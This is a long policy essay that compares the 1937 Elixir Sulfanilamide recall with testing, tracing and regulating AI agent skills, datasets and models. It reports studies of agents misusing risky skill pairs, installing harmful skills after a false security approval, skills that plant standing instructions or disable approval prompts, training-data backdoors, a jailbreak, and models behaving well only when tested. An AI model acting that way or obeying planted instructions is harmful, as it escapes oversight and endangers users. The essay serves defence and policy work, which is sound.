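Whether a risky pair does any harm depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models pairs of skills that together could download and run a program, and directly asked them to do it. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In a separate test of six models from other companies, the models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair, so the pair did not make them more likely to agree. A tester who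 has counted the risky pairs available to an agent still has to run the agent to find out whether it will use them.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested 150 pairs of skills in which one finds a target and the other can act on it, for example by changing access permissions. Harm followed in none of the trials with the first skill alone, 1.4% with the second alone and 33.6% with both. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on a target that the first skill could find. The differences between models are more informative. With the same pairs, the rate of harm was zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

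Permissions change the result too. Wang and colleagues assumed that all of an agent's skills share the same access. A host program that keeps skills apart, or limits which addresses they can contact, could make many of the risky pairs harmless. A skill that is safe in one company's system can therefore be dangerous in another's.

Massengill could have found the danger by testing DEG alone, because DEG was poisonous on its own. But some dangers in AI systems exist only when an agent has two tools together, and testing each tool separately can't find them.

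### What a pass is worth

Quick, simple tests are still worth running. In the example of 100,000 skills, Cisco's scanner caught 152 of the 160 malicious ones. Attackers often reuse a trick, as the ClawHavoc uploaders did with their fake helper program, and a simple rule can catch every copy. Bhardwaj found that pattern matching alone caught 250 of 270 malicious skills, and that adding a more complex analysis of how data moved through the code caught no others. Many of his test skills came from known attacks, which favours pattern matching. But *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a trained model that caught 97.4% of malicious skills from families absent from its training data, compared with 98.8% from families it was trained on. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) caught 95% of malicious skills and took a median of 5.3 seconds per skill.

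The main objection is that people and agents may take a pass to mean more than it does. Xie and colleagues tested this in agents by offering five models a harmful skill to install, 401 times each. On average, the models installed it 1.1% of the time, but 83.9% of the time when a security-review skill had first approved it. With the approval, Opus 4.5 went from never installing the harmful skill to always installing it, while its successor, Opus 4.6, installed it in a quarter of the trials. The experiment shows that a wrong approval can be worse than none, since the models nearly always refused without one. Because the approval was false by design, the experiment does not show how often real reviews mislead agents.

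Testing can also produce too many warnings. Yang and colleagues found that 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub get a SkillSpector warning against installing them, and a user who sees that warning so often will probably stop reading it.

Scans that take little effort are worth running on every skill, provided that any skill that raises an alarm is examined more closely and that passing does not rule out further checks. Bhardwaj notes that Cisco's documentation for its scanner includes the warning "no findings does not mean no risk". Koc and colleagues want registries to display the evidence behind each verdict. A user could then see that "clean" meant an automatic review of one version of the files, and that nobody had run the skill with the user's own agent, tools and permissions.

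## Tracing and withdrawing a harmful component

Every test misses some harmful products, and the remaining protection is to find them and stop their use. In 1937 inspectors recovered nearly all of the elixir in about a month, mostly by reading paper records and questioning people.

### The search for the elixir

The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York, three days after the AMA had heard from Tulsa. It sent inspectors to Massengill's headquarters in Bristol and its branches in Kansas City, New York and San Francisco. On 15 October, according to Buratovich, the company sent about 1,100 telegrams asking for unused stock to be returned at its expense. It did not mention that the elixir was poisonous, so a druggist who got the telegram had no reason to hurry or to contact customers who had taken a bottle home. Jack Fisher, a surgeon writing for the American Council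 on Science and Health (ACSH), says Samuel Massengill assured the inspectors that the company had already recalled every shipment. The FDA insisted that the company send a second round of telegrams, telling recipients to take back elixir they had already dispensed and warning that it "may be dangerous to life".

Ballentine writes that nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, along with state and local health officials. They started with the shipping records of four distributing houses and worked through wholesalers and drugstores towards the patients. At one business they checked 20,000 sales slips.

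Inspectors also had to question the company's 200 salesmen about the samples they had given out. One was supposed to be at a hotel in Washington, but the forwarding addresses there belonged to another man with the same name, and inspectors took four days to find the right man in Maryland. A salesman in Texas talked only after state authorities jailed him.

The records were less complete closer to the patient. Some drugstores had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they did not know. In East St. Louis, Illinois, druggists had filled 49 prescriptions, some of which identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old" or "Mrs. Jackson (no address)". In some small towns, agents stood in the street and asked passers-by whether they knew the people named on prescriptions, according to an Associated Press report reprinted by US Deadly Events.

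A woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her elixir. When he asked how, she said she had thrown the bottle out of the window. He found it unbroken in the alley, with enough left to kill a child.

Some doctors and druggists gave false accounts. A Georgia druggist said that only six ounces were gone from the gallon he had returned, and that the patient who took them was well. An inspector in Bristol found that 12 ounces were missing. His colleague in Georgia then learned from local gossip of two more buyers, both dead. A doctor in South Carolina said none of his five patients had died, but four patients had. The family of one had followed local custom and left his medicines on his grave, including a bottle with about an ounce of elixir.

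By 15 November, the FDA had traced all of the elixir except a few ounces bought by travellers and other people it could not find. The last victim had died on 31 October.

### How many more might have died

Ballentine says the searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons, so patients had drunk just under 5.9 gallons, or 2.4% of the total. Buratovich and Fisher both give 228 gallons recovered. Buratovich's figure is for the end of October, so later finds may explain some of the difference.

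If all 240 gallons had killed people at the same rate per gallon as the portion patients drank, the total would be the number of deaths divided by the gallons drunk, times 240. The table gives the result for both volumes, using the usual count of 105 deaths and the 73 that investigators were sure of in 1937.

| Elixir drunk | Deaths counted | Deaths if patients had drunk all 240 gallons |
|---|---|---|
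| 5.9 gallons | 105 | about 4,290 |
| 5.9 gallons | 73 | about 2,980 |
| 12 gallons | 105 | 2,100 |
| 12 gallons | 73 | 1,460 |

The Scientist says the recovery saved as many as 4,000 lives, which matches the first row. Fisher also says 4,000 people could have died, but his figures of 107 deaths and 228 gallons recovered imply only about 2,100, unless people spilled or threw away half of the missing elixir.

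The smaller volume fits the medical evidence better. If the 353 people known to have taken the elixir shared 5.9 gallons, each took about 51 g of diethylene glycol (DEG) on average, which is close to the 60 g average for adults who survived. Twelve gallons would mean about 104 g each, though any uncounted patients would lower that figure.

The figure of 4,000 overstates how many deaths the search itself prevented. Roughly 14,400 patients would have had to take the elixir to use up the whole supply, and the AMA was already warning the public through newspapers and radio. Many druggists would have stopped selling it even if no inspector had visited. The search mattered most for the few bottles already in people's homes.

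### What the searchers needed

To recall a product, someone has to know what is in it, who has it and how to reach them, and have the legal power to get it back. In 1937 the label did not list the solvent, so the AMA had to ask the company and analyse the elixir. The company knew which druggists and doctors it had supplied, but often nobody knew which patients had bought the medicine. Telegrams reached the trade quickly, but patients had to hear from the news or a visitor. The misbranding charge provided the legal power for 25 seizures.

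The same needs arise when someone discovers a harmful skill, library, dataset or model.

### A list of what is inside

When a library turns out to be dangerous, a company can use a bill of materials to look up which of its products contain it. Much of the information can come from a lock file, which records the exact version of every library a program uses. Li and colleagues found that 69.6% of the 4,259 ClawHub skills that use npm, the JavaScript registry, had no lock file, although more than 90% of mainstream npm projects have one. Two people who install a skill without a lock file a month apart may get different libraries, and the skill's author cannot tell which of them has the dangerous one.

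Bills of materials for models are patchier. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool collects whatever the publisher has disclosed and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

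The overall score is a rough guide because it partly measures the tool. Every model got full marks for required fields such as a serial number, and nearly every model got exactly 40% in another category because the tool filled in the same two of its five fields. The fields about the model itself, such as its evaluation, limitations and training data, are more revealing. On average, the bills contained 19.5% of them.

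The most useful of those fields for a recall is the list of training datasets, but only 38,542 of the models (39%) had one. If someone found false medical articles in a public dataset, a hospital could not look up whether most of these models were trained on it. Even when the dataset is listed, the version may not be. In 1937 the AMA's chemists analysed the elixir and found what its label had left out within about a day, but nobody can recover a full list of a model's training data from its weights.

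### A record of who has it

Registries count downloads, but the count does not include users' contact details or show how many people have a skill, because sites that automatically copy the registry inflate it. A registry that required an account for every installation could write to each user. However, the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied mainly index skills from public code repositories, so a user can take a skill directly from its repository without the registry having a record of it.

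A supplier that runs a tool on its own computers can trace its customers much more easily, because it can require them to log in. Asana, for example, could notify the customers who had used its faulty MCP server, though it waited 12 days to do so.

### Stopping it from working

How much a supplier or registry can do alone depends on where the component runs.

| Component | What the supplier or registry can stop at once | What may remain |
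|---|---|---|
| Tool on the supplier's own computers | all further use | data it has already sent elsewhere |
| Downloaded skill or library | new downloads | installed copies, republished copies and altered settings |
| Model run by its developer | all use of that version | other models trained on its output |
| Downloaded model weights | new downloads | every saved copy and every model built from one |

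A tool that runs on the supplier's computers is far easier to withdraw than the elixir was in 1937, because one engineer can switch it off for every customer in seconds. A registry can stop listing a skill almost as quickly, and doesn't need a misbranding charge to do so, but delisting doesn't affect copies that people have already installed.

Host programs could close part of this gap by checking a list of withdrawn skills and refusing to run them, as web browsers already do with harmful extensions. Users would have to trust whoever kept the list, since one mistaken entry could disable a useful tool for everyone. A user who had saved the skill's script could still run it outside the host program.

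### Copies under other names

Copies of a skill can remain after it is removed, because people copy skills freely. Li and colleagues looked for near-duplicates on ClawHub by breaking each skill's instructions and scripts into fragments. They grouped two skills together when at least 85% of their combined fragments appeared in both. This produced 2,538 groups, and 97 of the 100 groups checked were genuine duplicates. About a fifth of the groups involved copies by different authors. The flawed travel skill, for instance, existed in four versions, so removing one would have left three.

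*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old snapshot of ClawHub's catalogue and found that attackers deliberately republished the same skill under new names or accounts. The count includes these copies, so there were fewer than 76 distinct attacks.

A registry can't find copies of a flawed skill by fingerprint if the uploader has altered even one letter. Li and colleagues recommend grouping near-duplicates so that one alert or fix covers them all. The registry would still need to check each group before removing anything, since someone may have copied the skill to repair it.

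### Changes that outlast the component

Removing an unused bottle of the elixir left nothing harmful behind, but a malicious skill can change other files on the computer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that agents load certain files as standing instructions at the start of every session and cannot distinguish lines the user wrote from lines a skill added. A skill can also change the agent's settings so that dangerous actions no longer need approval. Deleting the skill does not reverse either change.

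In May 2026 a password-stealing program called Mini Shai-Hulud got into about 323 software libraries distributed through npm, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It added start-up commands to the settings of a coding agent and a code editor. Those commands ran the program again whenever someone opened the project, and looked for other projects on the computer to infect. A user who removed the bad package, cleared the agent's conversation history and switched to another model would still have been infected. Users had to inspect and rebuild the start-up settings, editor tasks, skills and plugins, including any settings synchronised from another machine. They also had to replace stolen keys, because the thief would still have them after the program was deleted.

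Some agents also write their own skills from records of past work. *SkillJack* (2026) found that skills written from poisoned records still caused violations in 8 of 25 test tasks after researchers deleted those records, compared with 10 before.

### Whether authors repair their skills

A registry doesn't have to withdraw a flawed skill if its author fixes it and users install the new version. Li and colleagues checked how often this happens by returning to ClawHub six months after their March 2026 survey. Of the 1,555 skills with a known vulnerability in a dependency, 1,279 were still listed. The researchers scanned the current library lists of those 1,279 skills with the same program and could determine what had happened to 16,153 skill-vulnerability pairs.

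The vulnerability was still there in 88.7% of those pairings. The skill's author had upgraded or removed the library in only 1.7%. In the remaining 9.6%, the vulnerability had disappeared for other reasons, probably often because the skill named a library without a version and the scanner now selected a newer one.

By then, developers had released new versions of 55% of the vulnerable skills, compared with 43% of all skills. They were updating other parts of the vulnerable skills but leaving the old libraries in place.

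An attacker could reach very few of these vulnerabilities, so this is less alarming than it sounds. It is more worrying that 83% of the 381 skills with a confirmed risk of some kind were still listed after six months. Some of their authors may have fixed the flaw, since the figure measures only whether the skill was still available. The researchers reported the confirmed flaws to the registry's operators, so some authors may never have heard about them.

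The registry removed one skill that the researchers had reported as probable malware. For skills that are flawed but not malicious, the researchers suggest that the registry publish warnings, starting with the flaws an attacker can reach, and check library versions when an author uploads a skill. This check would catch many of the vulnerable libraries, since most of the affected skills were already vulnerable when first published.

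### Where people report harm

By 1937 doctors routinely asked the AMA about unfamiliar drugs, according to Fisher, so the Tulsa doctors knew whom to telegraph. Their report of six deaths led to a national warning within a week.

Reports about AI components are more scattered. A flaw in a well-known library usually gets a CVE number, which lets scanners look for it, but one in a hobbyist's skill may be reported only in a research paper, a security company's blog or a complaint to the registry. Whatever the law requires a company to report, a user whose agent has leaked a file may not know about the leak, let alone which of a dozen skills caused it.

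Publishing everything at once can also cause harm. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* left some malicious skills out of its public list because they were still active or contained sensitive information. A registry can reduce this risk by removing a malicious skill before publishing its name and fingerprint. If a skill is flawed but not malicious, attackers can use a detailed warning to target any copy that users have not updated.

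### Data a model has already learned

Withdrawing a faulty model can be easy, but repairing it is much harder. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch every customer to an earlier version, if that version does not have the same fault.

The surest repair is to find the bad documents, remove them and train the model again. For the largest model in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, removing the 250 planted documents would mean repeating the other 99.99984% of the training. A commercial developer would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

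Developers save copies of the model's weights during training, so they could in principle go back to the last copy made before the model saw a bad document. That helps if all the bad documents arrived late. But if 250 bad documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average after 1/251 of the training, or about 0.4%, so developers would have to repeat almost all of it.

Machine unlearning takes less computation than retraining the model without the harmful data. It adjusts the finished weights to make the model behave as though it had never seen that data. One common method trains the model further to make the unwanted text less likely. As of 2026, no unlearning method works reliably for large language models. The model may stop giving an answer while keeping much of the knowledge behind it, and a little more training on related text can bring the answer back. Stronger adjustments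 tend to damage other abilities, because the same weights also hold unrelated knowledge.

Confirming that unlearning has worked is also difficult. The ideal comparison is with a model trained without the bad data, but the developer chose unlearning to avoid the expense of that retraining. To check that a backdoor is gone, the tester also needs to know its trigger.

A developer can instead leave the weights alone and check the model's output, as Alber and colleagues did with their database of medical facts. This protects people who use the model through the developer's own service. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the check, and the developer cannot delete those copies.

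## Current law and the case for approval before release

Nobody can recall every copy of a skill or a set of model weights, so it matters whether anyone has a legal duty to check them before use. As of December 2026, no such duty exists for most AI components. The closest laws place the duty on companies that sell certain finished products, and the two broadest of these laws are not yet fully in force.

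### Who has to check components now

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, keeps its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The company that puts such a system on the market is its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text of the Act's rules on suppliers, requires the provider to sign a written agreement with anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or other component. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its obligations.

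Article 25 does not require the supplier to test the component. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must protect the finished system, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models. Panama's glycerin also came with paperwork from its suppliers, but the paperwork protected nobody because the factory did not test the drums.

People who give away open-source tools do not need an agreement, though suppliers of general-purpose AI models do. A company that builds a system to rank job applicants would need an agreement with a firm that sold it a tool for reading CVs, but not with a hobbyist who published a similar tool for free. The company would be responsible for the finished system either way. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages open-source developers to document their work. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source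 Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three other open-source exemptions in the Act.

A company that markets a general-purpose assistant for ranking job applicants also takes on a provider's duties, even if it built nothing itself. The assistant's original developer must then give the company technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. But the developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many developers will presumably add this restriction to their terms.

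*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles allow for. An agent that finds and installs its own skills is hard to fit into those roles, because nobody at the provider has chosen the supplier.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models for companies that build on them since August 2025, among other duties.

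The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. From December 2027, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds third-party components into a product, including free open-source ones. It must also list at least the libraries the product uses directly in a bill of materials, and tell a component's maintainer about any vulnerability it finds. These requirements would catch many of the outdated libraries that Li and colleagues found on ClawHub, but only where a company had built the skill into something it sells. The law does not cover a hobbyist who publishes a skill for free, with no business behind it.

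The closest American rule is section 524B, which Congress added to the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. A company that wants to sell a medical device with software that can connect to the internet must now give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale and a bill of materials listing the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The bill of materials is similar to the full list of a new medicine's components that the 1938 Act required. FDA guidance adds that a manufacturer who uses off-the-shelf software gives up control over its development but is still responsible for the safety of the device.

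Three US states have passed AI safety laws, but these laws regulate the companies that train the largest models. California already requires those companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

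None of the three laws imposes a duty on a skill's author or a registry's operator. California's law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The elixir did harm on that scale, but the thefts of passwords and cryptocurrency through ClawHub probably did not.

The table applies these laws to the free travel skill that an employee installs for her agent.

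| Law | Who has duties | Applies from | Does it cover the free skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | providers and their commercial suppliers | December 2027 (August 2028 for AI built into regulated products) | only as part of a high-risk system |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | manufacturers | December 2027 for most duties | only if a manufacturer builds it into a product |
| US section 524B | makers of connected medical devices | March 2023 | only as part of a medical device |
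| California SB 53 | developers of the largest models | January 2026 | no |
| New York RAISE Act | developers of the largest models | January 2027 | no |
| Illinois SB 315 | developers of the largest models | January 2027 | no |

The employee added the skill herself after her employer bought the host program, so the program's manufacturer could argue that it never built the skill into anything. Privacy law may hold her employer responsible for a leak of passengers' identity numbers, but only after it happens.

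### The argument for approval

Javorsky uses the elixir as her main example in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. She is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. In her account, Congress did not act until the scandal forced it to. She wants developers of the most powerful AI models to prove to an agency that their models are safe before releasing them. The agency would be able to inspect the models and the companies' records.

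Javorsky is slightly wrong to call the elixir "improperly prepared". Massengill's factory followed its formula exactly, but the formula itself was unsafe. An inspector looking for manufacturing mistakes would have found none, so the example supports her demand for safety tests better than she suggests.

Her argument about competition is harder to rebut than her historical one. Tests take money and time, so a company that runs them voluntarily falls behind a rival that does not. If every company must pass them, none is at a disadvantage for being careful. She adds that software is harder to recall than a drug, and that developers should keep reporting problems after release because a controlled test never fully matches real use.

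The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but concludes that a regulator has most power over a company just before its product goes on sale. Afterwards, the company has its customers, and the regulator has to persuade or sue. Drug companies' record supports this. The makers of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 had committed to 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later, according to research cited in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

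The institute also credits the FDA with producing knowledge about drugs. Before companies needed evidence to sell a drug, they had little reason to find out how it worked or to share what they learned. AI developers are in a similar position now, and an approval rule would give them a reason to investigate and document their systems. The institute thinks the FDA's method suits finished applications best, because testers can check whether a product works safely for a particular job. General-purpose models are harder to test this way because they aren't built for one job and their possible harms are too many to list in advance.

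In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, again argued for approval before release. Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reported the proposal in Entrepreneur. In IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton points out that a drug company has to convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and argues that AI should face at least that kind of requirement. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants developers to assemble the evidence and independent experts to judge it before release, but does not want to stop AI. He also said that things could get much worse within a year or two, but called this speculation.

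According to the IT之家 report, OpenAI had just held back its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. An opponent of approval before release could say that the testing worked without a law requiring it. Hinton could reply that OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and decided what counted as failing.

Javorsky and Hinton are talking about powerful AI models, and the AI Now Institute is talking mostly about finished applications. None of them proposes requiring the developer of a free calendar skill to convince a government agency that the skill is safe.

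### The argument against approval

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said an agency that forced developers to hire a team of lawyers before each release would slow progress.

Yet only weeks earlier the federal government had made Anthropic withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's 5.6. The administration opposes a permanent approval agency but has blocked releases case by case, which may leave companies with less certainty than an agency would. A drug company under the 1938 Act knew what evidence to file, how long the review could take and which court would hear its appeal, while a developer that gets a sudden government order has no such assurance.

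Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to an agency for a different reason. He reads the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House, so a president could dismiss an AI regulator for blocking a favoured company's model or for refusing to block a rival's. Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide despite heavy pressure from its American seller. She probably could not have done so if the president had wanted the drug approved and could have replaced the head of her agency.

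In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an 'FDA for Algorithms'*, American policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warn that licensing would lead to "technological stagnation" (the AI Now Institute reprints the passage). They give the same warning about mandatory audits and wider liability for developers, so they would also reject most of the milder alternatives.

### What drug approval has cost

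The best evidence for these objections comes from medicines. Javorsky, who favours approval, reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames regulators' growing caution for part of the fall. Officials have reason to be cautious because they face a scandal if they approve a dangerous drug, but rarely hear about the patients who die waiting for a good one.

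The eightyfold figure doesn't measure how much of the decline regulation caused. Researchers probably found the easiest drugs first, as Javorsky acknowledges, and new drugs have to compete with good ones already on sale.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to isolate the effect of a 1962 law that required proof that new drugs were effective. American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from the exclusion of useless ones. But introductions also fell in Britain over those years, so the American law cannot fully explain the decline. His findings also concern proof of effectiveness, which costs far more to obtain than a safety test like the one Massengill skipped.

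Most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments a company has to run before it applies, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, so hiring more officials to speed up the decision would save little. Large companies can afford the experiments more easily, and small drug companies often have to sell themselves to a large one or take its money. Javorsky worries that AI start-ups, which already depend on big technology companies for computing power, would end up in the same position.

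AI is now adding to the FDA's own workload. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, predicts a growing number of drugs discovered with AI and pressure on the FDA to accept shorter or smaller trials. The centre opposes accepting weaker evidence, because a drug that looks promising in computer models can still harm people for reasons no model has captured. A regulator of AI tools would have even more to review, since AI already helps to write most new MCP servers.

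An approval agency can also approve a product it shouldn't. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of the 11 voting members of its outside panel had said that the main study showed the drug worked. A congressional investigation found that FDA officials had worked too closely with the manufacturer. Fees from drug companies pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget, which gives critics another reason to doubt its independence.

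Exemptions are another weakness. Since 1994, American companies have been able to sell dietary supplements without FDA approval as long as they do not claim to treat a disease. Javorsky puts that market at $40 billion and says many sellers make such claims anyway. The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source tools is easier to justify, because volunteers would stop publishing if they had to sign contracts with strangers. But free components are also the ones that users of AI agents install most casually, and an exemption is hard to withdraw once a large market depends on it.

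### The conditions that make approval work

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a rule that makes a company test its product and lets a regulator use the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA. From that history, he and Ezell identify six conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs.

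The elixir would have met all six. It was one product with one formula, made by one known company. Animal tests could have revealed the danger, and an inspector could have checked whether anyone had run them. Massengill could not have secretly sold it through druggists across the country, and there were few enough drug manufacturers for an agency to deal with.

Carpenter and Ezell apply their conditions only to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The table extends those conditions to skills and training datasets, using evidence on both from 2025 and 2026.

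| Condition | Skill in a public registry | Training dataset | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | partly: the files are fixed, but they may call on outside pages and libraries | partly: one copy is easy to identify, but developers filter and mix datasets | yes for the original, no for modified copies |
| Identifiable firms | no for authors, yes for registries | partly: collectors are often known, but the writers of the text are not | yes |
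| Tests that measure risk | partly | hardly | partly |
| Observable testing | yes, if the registry runs the tests | hardly | partly: developers choose what outsiders see |
| Observable development | no | no | mostly, because training takes huge data centres |
| Manageable number of firms | no for authors, yes for registries | no | yes, for now |

The number of new skills would overwhelm an agency that had to approve each one before release. The FDA approves about 50 entirely new drugs in a typical year, while the ClawHub registry gained nearly 19,000 skills between March and the end of May 2026. If an examiner spent one day on each, these additions would have kept nearly 300 people busy full time, not counting updates. Many of the skills are copies, which would take less time to review, but ClawHub is only one registry.

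An agency would also have little leverage over the authors. Drug companies try to keep the FDA's trust because most of their future profits depend on drugs it has not yet approved. A hobbyist who publishes one skill has no such reason to keep an agency's trust, and an attacker can abandon an account and open another. If the agency refused a skill, its author could put it in a code repository, where an AI agent could still install it.

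Registries meet the conditions much better than authors do. There are few of them, their operators are known, and they can run the same tests on every upload. Any workable approval rule for skills would therefore have to apply to registries.

Datasets are the hardest to approve before release, mainly because no test reliably finds a backdoor or planted falsehoods. To find out what a dataset does, someone has to train a model on it, and a different model trained on the same text might behave differently.

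An agency would also struggle to know when anyone was using a dataset, since most of the models Erfan and colleagues studied list no datasets. Approval might be practical for a few widely used public collections, much as the 1938 Act had the government certify batches of coal-tar dyes. But the certificate would apply to one fixed copy, and a web archive gains pages every month.

A few well-known companies make frontier models, and training one takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that both facts may change as training gets cheaper.

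The product is harder to define for AI than for drugs. A drug molecule is the same in every patient, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of people who took it. Customers adapt an AI model with further training, tools and instructions, so an incident with one version may reveal little about another. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also alter them without telling the developer. Javorsky concedes that openly available models would be "nearly impossible to regulate", but thinks this matters less while only a handful of companies can afford to train the most powerful models.

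Carpenter and Ezell consider measurement perhaps the most serious obstacle. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has standard blood tests and known rates, and a trial can include enough patients to count the cases. If n patients take a drug and none is harmed, the true risk is probably below 3/n, because at any higher risk the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5%. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore suggests a risk below one in 1,000.

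The same calculation is much less reassuring for an AI model. If a tester runs it 3,000 times and nothing bad happens, the risk per use could still be just under one in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean almost 1,000 harmful results daily. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for the cases that testers left out. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past cases to count. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the stress tests of American mortgage lenders before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may learn to behave well when someone is testing it.

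The other main obstacle they identify is enforcement. When they wrote in 2024, regulators saw little of what went on inside AI companies, while more than 60,000 government examiners monitored American banks. Outsiders have since gained more access. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month in spring 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards) that worked on every kind of request. The companies allowed these tests voluntarily, and neither body could have stopped a release.

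Approval before release could still become workable for AI even if some of the conditions for it are not met in 2026. The 1906 drug law had no approval step either, and Carpenter and Ezell describe how approval developed over most of a century alongside pharmacology and statistics. The law itself created some of these conditions for drugs. Companies register their trials, for instance, because they cannot get approval otherwise. Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as compulsory reports, and learning from the results. They also acknowledge that some of the worst possible AI accidents might leave no chance to apply what was learned.

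### Lighter alternatives

The law could require registries to check what they distribute. A registry could scan every new version, test the riskiest skills in a sandbox and refuse any skill that takes its instructions from an outside web page. These checks would cost much less than drug approval and would have stopped the crudest ClawHavoc uploads. Checking every update would also have given Vercel a chance to catch the cloned skills that turned malicious after six days. But a legal duty to scan might lead registries to buy whichever scanner raises the fewest alarms, so a sensible rule would also require them to publish what they checked and how often they had been wrong. The rule would not cover skills that people download directly from a code repository.

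**Liability** would make whoever assembles the finished product pay for the harm it does. The assembler chooses the components and is the only party able to test them together. A revised EU directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer even if the fault was in somebody else's component. Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is not. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The AI Now Institute notes that it is hard to trace harm to one part of an AI system, and this presumption addresses that problem.

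The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, but it does not count a leak of private information as damage. It would therefore not cover the accidents at Asana and OpenAI. Liability also does not reliably make companies careful. Massengill did not test the elixir despite the prospect of civil claims, and a manufacturer that does not suspect a danger will not pay to look for it.

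Gadinis prefers independent audits modeled on accounting. Accountants' own professional bodies began writing international standards in 1973. In 2001 they handed the work to full-time experts who had left their industry jobs, and since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Gadinis thinks AI companies already have most of the necessary internal procedures but lack a written standard and outsiders to check that each company has followed it.

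Accounting offers only mixed support for audits, because Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. An audit of procedures can also miss a bad product if the procedures omit a crucial test, as Massengill's omitted toxicity testing. For components, audits make most sense at a registry or a large model developer, since nobody will pay to audit a free skill.

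The remaining option is **approval only for high-risk uses**. A tool that recommends drug doses would need approval, but one that summarises a newsletter would not. This fits the AI Now Institute's view that testing works best on a finished application with a specific use. The 1938 Act likewise judged the whole mixture. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach but is less strict, because providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves.

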